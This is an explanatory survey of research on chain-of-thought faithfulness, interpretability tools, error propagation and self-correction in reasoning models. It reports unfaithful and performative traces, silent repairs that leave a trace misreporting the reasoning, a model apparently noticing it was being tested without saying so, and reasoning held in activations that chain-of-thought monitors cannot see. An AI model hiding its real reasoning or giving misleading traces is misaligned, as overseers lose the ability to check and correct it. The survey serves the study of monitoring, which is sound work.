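Researchers trained models on three kinds of altered example. The first paired a question with a reasoning trace that led to a wrong answer, and the model had to give that answer. The second added a misleading cue to the question but kept the correct trace and answer. The third removed the question. After training, the researchers blocked the models' access to the question while they wrote the answer.

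On a set of easy science questions, replacing the trace with dots originally changed only 4.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. With both the block and the training, it changed 63.6%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 92.2% to 94.4%. Most of the effect came from the block, since replacing the trace changed 61.0% of answers with the block alone and only 7.8% with the training alone.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. A model that can see neither the question nor a real trace can do little but guess among the options, so its answer will often change. Wang and colleagues also note that the network's internal record of the trace can still carry information about the question. A model could therefore choose an answer before writing the trace and pass it on through that record. The answer would then depend on the trace even if the visible steps were a rationalisation.

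Faithfulness and accuracy can also be hard to train together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that a model learned little when rewards for the two were combined, apparently because the two rewards cancelled each other out. Training on one set of logic problems improved accuracy on that set by 5.7% but did not improve faithfulness.

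Evidence on ordinary training is mixed. Basu and Chakraborty think reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is why some models depend most on their written steps. But they cite work in which rewarding right answers made traces 10 to 14 points less faithful. Xin found that in Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights, the training they received after learning to predict text made almost no difference to how closely they followed their steps.

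### What developers report

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but used different methods. Google DeepMind did not systematically include such tests in its safety reports, although it had studied the subject in separate research.

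Anthropic's reports consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, with less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's report suggested that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks without any trace than earlier models could. The argument that a model must use its written steps therefore applies to fewer tasks, and developers would have to keep retesting which ones.

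Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results from several kinds of test, because each kind misses some failures. Hint tests check for answers that the model justifies afterwards, and cutting or corrupting steps shows whether the answer depends on them. Paraphrasing can reveal whether a trace carries information in its exact wording that a reader would not notice. Davies and Bearman also want results from before and after the later stages of training, to show whether those stages made traces less faithful.

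Most published results come from developers' private tests, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce them. Davies and Bearman therefore also want qualified outsiders to have access to raw traces. Anyone who can question a model can look for contradictory answers, but if the developer releases only a summary of the reasoning, outsiders cannot corrupt a step or search the full reasoning for a hint.

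## Can the computation inside the network be checked?

Tests that delete steps or plant hints do not examine the computation inside the network. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every number the network computes, but the numbers are hard to understand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies in training, and that these are spread over billions of computations for every word. Even the developers cannot read these computations.

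### From numbers to concepts

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers for every token, changes it and passes it on. The last list determines the probabilities for the next token. These lists are the model's **activations**. Unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends, activations are different for every text.

A **probe** is a small program that learns to predict something from activations. To build one for Texas, a researcher could record activations while the model reads thousands of sentences, some about Texas and some not, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If it works on new sentences, the activations contain information about Texas, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. When a model reads "Which river runs through Dallas?", a probe might detect Texas even if the model recalls the river from the word "Dallas" alone.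 To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

Most units of the network, or neurons, respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say the usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. They therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the original. The transcoder has far more units, but only a few are active at a time. These units are called **features**, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

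An **attribution graph** shows how features combine to produce one output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a Dallas feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has a weight of 0.5, the Dallas feature adds 2 to the Texas feature's input. The Texas feature becomes active if its total input passes a threshold.

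Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth.

### Texas, on the way from Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that, according to the attribution graph, the model first determined that Dallas is in Texas and then combined "Texas" with "say a capital" to get Austin. The model used Texas as an intermediate result, although the state appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

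The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should have made no difference. The blogger shelvia-w points out in a summary of the work that the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so memory may still have helped. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much each path normally contributes.

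*ADAG* (2026) reports a similar experiment on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers grouped related features and changed the activity of one group at a time. After they changed a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of Austin was 52.7%, followed by Oklahoma at 22.1%. Changing a group for capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had found the state but not gone on to its capital. After a change to a group for the capitals of western states, the probability of Austin was still 96.5%.

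### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of a small 18-layer model with transcoder features and compared the result with the original model on prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely next token in only 50% of cases.

For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the substitute model's output match the original's exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes with no arrows leading into them, so the graph doesn't show where they come from. The substitute could also produce the same output through a different mechanism. To check for this, the researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether other features respond as the graph predicts. These responses generally matched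 the predictions, with some deviations.

The graph also doesn't explain why attention, the process that moves information from one token to another, moves particular information. The method holds attention fixed, so the graph shows only what moved. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and shows hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by directing attention. A reader who took the graph as complete would conclude that the word was nearly irrelevant.

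### Finding wrong steps from the graph

People had mostly used attribution graphs to study one example at a time. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked whether a program could use them to tell right reasoning steps from wrong ones. Their method has four stages:

1. Replace part of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder and let this modified model solve problems.
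2. For each step it writes, trace the strongest influences backwards from the output to build an attribution graph.
3. Keep the parts of the graph that account for about 80% of the influence, and summarise them as a list of statistics.
4. Train a classifier to predict from the statistics whether the step is right.

The classifier uses statistics about the graph, not the text of the step or the meaning of any feature. Some describe the graph as a whole, such as the number of active features and how certain the model was of its output. Others describe how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in. The rest describe the graph's shape, including how densely connected it is and whether a few nodes act as hubs.

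Zhao and colleagues used arithmetic expressions, true-or-false logic expressions and school word problems. A program labelled the steps in the first two, and a larger language model labelled those in the word problems. The researchers reviewed a substantial share of the larger model's labels. They compared the classifier with ten other methods, five using the output probabilities of the model being checked and five using its activations. In the table, the ranking score is the chance, in percent, that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50.

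| Kind of problem | Ranking score: graph / best other method | Right steps flagged in order to catch 95% of wrong ones: graph / best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 / 76.5 | 37.1% / 63.3% |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 / 58.8 | 79.2% / 88.4% |
| School word problems | 70.2 / 62.6 | 79.6% / 86.3% |

The graph classifier did best on every kind of problem, and two ordinary probes did little better than guessing. But only the arithmetic result is close to being useful for checking. In the logic problems, just 0.2% of steps were wrong, or 20 in every 10,000. A checker that caught 19 of those 20 would also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

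Wrong steps are hard to isolate because their graphs resemble those of many right steps. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs' statistics, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of right ones, so a graph in that cluster could belong to either kind of step. Some regions contained only right steps, and a graph that falls there is evidence that the step is right.

The classifier also transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on word problems, less than the best method that doesn't use graphs. After training on word problems, it scored 45.8 on logic, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks go wrong in different ways inside the network. This may hurt the classifier because it relies on how active features are, which probably depends a lot on the subject. In a further experiment on arithmetic, removing the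 statistics about the activity and influence of features hurt its performance the most, and removing those about the graph's shape hurt it the least.

Training one classifier on all three kinds of problem mostly solved this. It scored 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on word problems, about the same as the specialised classifiers, but only 65.2 on logic, where the specialised one scored 75.9. This helps a developer who knows what kinds of problem a model will be given, but it isn't evidence that the classifier would recognise errors in a new subject.

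### Correcting a step from inside

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to repair errors. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication. In the graph for that step, a last-layer feature associated with multiplying was unusually active. The researchers reran the model up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

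Zhao and colleagues corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. These interventions are better evidence than the classifier's scores that the graphs can reveal causes, because changing the suspected cause changed the result. But two repairs don't establish a success rate, and both required a person to work out what the feature meant. Zhao and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

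They also say that the method takes too much computation for routine checking. They did not compare it with process reward models. A calculator would catch every wrong sum with very little computation. The graph's advantage is that it can help a developer find out why a model made a mistake.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

A probe can also estimate when a model has settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

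- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to stop and answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the trace had reached.

The probe had to combine activations from many tokens. Probes that used only one token's activations did little better than guessing, probably because no single token in a long trace reliably encodes the answer.

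On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, but the model reading the text could not identify the answer until much later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to end.

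On the harder, graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three predictions began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader of the text improved over a trace, with a difference of 0 meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text was a less reliable guide than DeepSeek-R1's, even on the harder questions.

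How difficult a question is also depends on the model. On the easier questions, the probe could almost immediately predict the answers of the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. For a related model with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of these traces, since a person who is 90% sure of an answer may still have good reason to check it. On a Python question, DeepSeek-R1 first applied the rules of an older version, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. Step 38 of the trace corrected the version to Python 3, as the question specified, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. When Boppana and colleagues cut traces off once the probe's confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept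 97% of the accuracy. The small loss suggests that the later reasoning sometimes corrects a mistake.

Expressions of doubt also reflected some real uncertainty. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as frequent in traces with constant high confidence (2.0 per 100 steps) as in the others (4.5). But they did not consistently come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction, so a reader cannot use them to tell when those changes happened.

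### Reasoning that never becomes text

The Texas step took place within a single pass through the layers, and the number of layers limits how many such steps a model can take before it has to write out an intermediate result. **Recurrent depth** relaxes this limit by running some of the layers several times for each token. A network with 60 layers that runs 40 of them three times does as much computation per token as one with 140 layers. The results of the extra passes are activations, so they never appear in the reasoning trace.

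On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this technique. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes reactions from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, did not know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but he feared OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worried that later models might reason almost entirely in their activations. The reports described Astra's use of the technique as limited.

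OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that preserving and using chain-of-thought monitoring was "a core goal of our current research program". In the words Slashdot quotes, he neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses recurrent depth. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that Pachocki has warned against a race toward AI that people can't monitor. In a 2025 paper, Pachocki and his co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning.

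OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki also co-wrote, examines how well models solve problems without a chain of thought. Models that are better at predicting text do this better, and some changes to the network's design also help. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect measure of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

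The trend appears at more than one company. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that, according to OpenAI, Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reasoning in activations affects some checks more than others. The validity of a Lean proof doesn't depend on how the model found it. Checkers that read a trace can still test every step in it, but the trace may contain fewer steps with larger gaps between them. If a model answers the bulb question with "144 bulbs, so 96 work", the checker has to work out the missing intermediate figure, 48, itself. This is easy here but could be very hard in a long argument.

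### Translating activity into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, inspectors will need other ways to read it. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain networks fully by breaking them into features and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now puts more weight on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He cites the decline in monitorability and the need to investigate incidents in which models have misbehaved, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

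One of the newer tools translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. For an activation from the Dallas prompt, a description that mentioned Texas and a capital city should allow a better reconstruction than one that mentioned only geography.

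This resembles testing a formalisation by translating it back into English, and it has a similar weakness. A description may contain enough correct information for a good reconstruction and still include a false claim. The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down, and they confirmed their findings with other methods.

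Other tools produce less than a full sentence. The Jacobian lens, for example, estimates how changes in a model's middle-layer activations would affect later ones, and uses this to read out the concepts represented in those layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version was more reliable at finding intermediate results in a model's reasoning, like Texas in the Dallas example. They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

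Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on such tools, but his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

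## How do errors spread through a long chain of reasoning, and what stops them?

Outside formal proof, every check described so far misses some wrong steps, and even a small error rate per step can make a long chain likely to contain an error. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

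According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a chain of N steps, each wrong with probability ε, succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. This assumes that errors are independent and that the answer is right only if every step is right, so later steps cannot correct a mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to calculate how long a chain can be before its chance of success falls to one half. The length is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the reliability of each step, which gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. This gain of 0.9 percentage points looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it allows chains ten times as long.

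### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, a checker catches 90% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes every rejected step. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, 990 are right, 9 are wrong and rejected, and 1 is wrong but passes. So 990 of the 991 accepted steps are right, and the same ratio holds when the model redoes the 9 rejected steps. The chance that all the steps in a 100-step chain end up right is (990/991)¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake would do worse, because each repetition gives the checker another chance to miss it.

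The model could instead attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. A step then goes wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance that all 100 steps are right is (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

This figure depends on the three attempts being independent. Suppose a tenth of the errors are shared, so all three attempts fail together 0.1% of the time, and each attempt also has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own. The chance of a wrong majority is then about 0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³, or 0.00124, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right falls to about 88%. Extra attempts could raise this only to about 90%, or 0.999¹⁰⁰, because they can't remove the shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion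 with a more general model, in which even a very large committee still makes some errors.

The chance of success is also higher if some steps don't matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so a few decisive points determine reliability. If only 10 of the 100 steps mattered, the chance of success would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. But the decisive steps may also be the hardest, in which case accuracy on them would be below 99%.

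### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors in real traces tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models lost track of the state of a problem in 3.1% of steps that followed a right step and 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one. A chain that has gone wrong once is therefore more likely to go wrong again. The higher rate does not reduce the chance of a flawless chain, because it applies only after an error.

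Sinha and colleagues investigated why, using a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

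The longer history was part of the problem, since later turns were less accurate even when the researchers replaced all the model's earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong answers into the history. Models with over 200 billion weights were almost unaffected by a long correct history but still became less accurate after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

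Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their traces did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But the task is not a strict chain, because a model can add the numbers in groups.

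### Voting on answers and voting on steps

In **self-consistency**, a model solves the whole problem several times and gives its most common answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on school word problems. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one attempt to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. When copies of the model debated the answer instead, accuracy with nine responses was only 83.0%.

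In a long chain, voting on the final answer can be much less reliable than voting on each step. In the 100-step example, a whole chain is right 37% of the time, so at least two of three chains will be right only 30% of the time. Voting on each step uses the same number of attempts and gets the whole chain right 97% of the time. A final vote can still work if the wrong chains end in many different answers, because the right answer may then be the most common one even at 37%. In Sinha and colleagues' task, majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps models could complete.

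Using different models does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

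In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much the errors of different models overlap when they make rough estimates of quantities, and found a correlation of 0.591. By the standard formula, n answers whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 answers are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65.

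How much shared errors limit voting depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics set were answered incorrectly by every model tested, so no vote among the models could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model.

### A million steps without an error

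*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used step-by-step voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks when they wrote out the whole solution.

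Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. Their system repeated the following procedure for every move:

1. Give the model the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy, and ask for the next move and the position after it.
2. Discard the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. Collect more replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
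4. Pass the winning position to a fresh copy of the model, which sees none of the earlier work.

The strategy was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

If a reply is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

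pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong and an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, a wrong answer is accepted about once in a billion steps. The chance of any error in the puzzle's 1,048,575 moves is then about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of completing the puzzle would be practically zero. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains practical for very long tasks. The system made every move correctly.

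The formula assumes independent replies, but some steps were unusually difficult. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues published a sample of wrong replies for this step, in which the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one.

Discarding overlong or wrongly formatted replies reduced such shared errors, measured as steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, although these replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Confused reasoning was also often the cause of wrongly formatted replies. Voting cannot correct a step on which a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, because extra votes make the wrong answer more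 likely to win.

The method suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. In the Towers of Hanoi, the researchers could supply the strategy, and a short description of the position contained everything the model needed. Each step also had exactly one right answer, so a program could count identical replies. In a research problem, nobody knows the steps beforehand, and two good suggestions for the next step may have little in common.

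Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether models can carry out a plan, not devise one, and that a short program can solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, models also proposed and voted on ways of splitting up a multiplication, and reached the target success rate of 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers. Like the puzzle, multiplication has a well-known method, so this is only a small step towards open-ended problems.

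### Can models correct themselves?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school word problems and try again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the known answers to stop it from revising correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. They concluded that models could not properly judge their own reasoning. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) separately tested whether models could find errors and whether they could correct them, and found that models could often repair a wrong step once told where it was.

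Reasoning models are much better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared models on a benchmark where the task is to find the first wrong step in a trace. The table shows how often GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it.

| Kind of problem | GPT-4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing sequences of brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% |
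| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% |

A model that can find errors on request may not do so while solving a problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that their final accuracy depended largely on whether the first answer in the trace was right. The models also rechecked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones.

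*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports better results for self-correction. Among traces that already contained an error, the recovery rate was 39 points higher in those with self-correction. This is a correlation, and models may correct themselves more often when an error is easy to fix. Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks where step-by-step computation helps, but less often on a logic test.

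Self-correction seems weakest on open-ended tasks. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write test questions without copying existing ones. Reflecting on their failures improved their results somewhat, but 85% of attempts after reflection repeated the same kind of failure, and reasoning models did no better than others. A wrong sum is a definite error that a model can look for, but a model that has misunderstood a rule may misapply it again when checking its work.

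### Errors planted in a trace

Von Recum and colleagues measured recovery directly by interrupting the traces of nine reasoning models at various points and inserting disruptions, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own trace eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time, and the two strongest recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps with some reasoning in between.

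Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". About 15% of the sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after a disruption. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a trace in a more assertive style, without changing its content, only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and accuracy fell. Correcting an inserted wrong step made traces longer. Seven of the nine models wrote 9% to 20% more, while one wrote nearly five times as much.

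Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much worse results for several of the same models. They started each model's reasoning with a complete wrong solution, or with reasoning about an unrelated question, and let the model continue. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92% below its normal level. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy, but after a complete wrong solution it still reached at most about half its normal level.

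The studies differ in how much sound reasoning the model had left. After a single wrong step, a model can return to the correct reasoning that came before it, while Yang and colleagues' models started with only misleading text. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that every model had already solved. Model size also matters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report that planted mathematical errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and larger models' accuracy by much less.

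A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training corrected the error about a third as often when it was in their own answer, an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because the examples used to train ordinary chat models hardly ever contain corrections.

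Planted errors probably make models look better at self-correction than they are, because the models often would not have made those errors themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A reminder to check may not be enough for models to catch the rest.

### Better answers, worse records

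A correction helps readers of the trace only if the model writes it down. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that models' corrections of planted errors ranged from open acknowledgements to subtle, unannounced changes.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how common silent repairs were. In one case, they planted "3 + 4 = 6" in a trace, which then reached the wrong total of $20, but the model still gave the correct final answer of $18. On school word problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error in the trace in under 6%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% of the errors in the trace and repaired another 20.1% silently.

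The models might make these silent repairs because they memorised the answers or solved the problem again from the question. Phan and colleagues tested these explanations by writing new problems and by hiding the question, and the repairs persisted. They conclude that the network detects the error internally. However, a trace may still contain enough of the question for a model to solve the problem again, so hiding the question does not fully rule out the second explanation.

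Silent repair was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes, occurring in at most 1.9% of all answers. Phan and colleagues' figures imply that, on school word problems, the model's final answer was right only 5% to 11% of the time when its trace reached a wrong answer without interference.

A model's activations can contain evidence of an error that the model doesn't correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations, and it scored right traces above wrong ones 95% of the time. Yet the models rated their confidence almost as high for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). Four attempts to use the probe's signal to correct errors failed. Phan and colleagues had more success with a different signal, the average difference in activations between silently repaired and undisturbed runs. Adding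 this difference to a model's activations made the model better at spotting mistakes.

Silent repair makes a system more robust but its reasoning harder to trace. In the light-bulb example, the user gets the right number of working bulbs, 96, from a trace that wrongly gives the total as 134. That is enough for someone who needs only the answer, but anyone who reuses the total will carry the error into another calculation. A checker that rejects every chain with a wrong step will also reject this right answer. A developer who counts the wrong steps in such traces will misjudge how often the final answers are wrong.

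Correcting errors openly in the trace avoids this conflict but makes the trace longer. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't directly encourage open correction, but developers can teach it with examples. Tsui trained a model on just 5,306 traces containing corrections, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%.

In Meyerson and colleagues' system, later steps can almost never silently repair earlier ones. Each copy of the model sees only the previous move and the position it receives, so if that position is wrong, the copy has no earlier work from which to recover the right one. The votes therefore have to catch an error before the system passes it on. The same limit means that the log of winning positions shows exactly what each later step started from, though not how each copy chose its move.

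## Must a person be able to follow the reasoning?

A short program can check every move in a log of more than a million puzzle moves, so nobody has to read it. Since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, people have disputed whether this kind of check is enough for a mathematical proof.

### A proof that nobody could survey

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. They showed that it would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than a thousand. For each arrangement, they also showed that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original. So no map needs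 a fifth colour. Checking the arrangements took over 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

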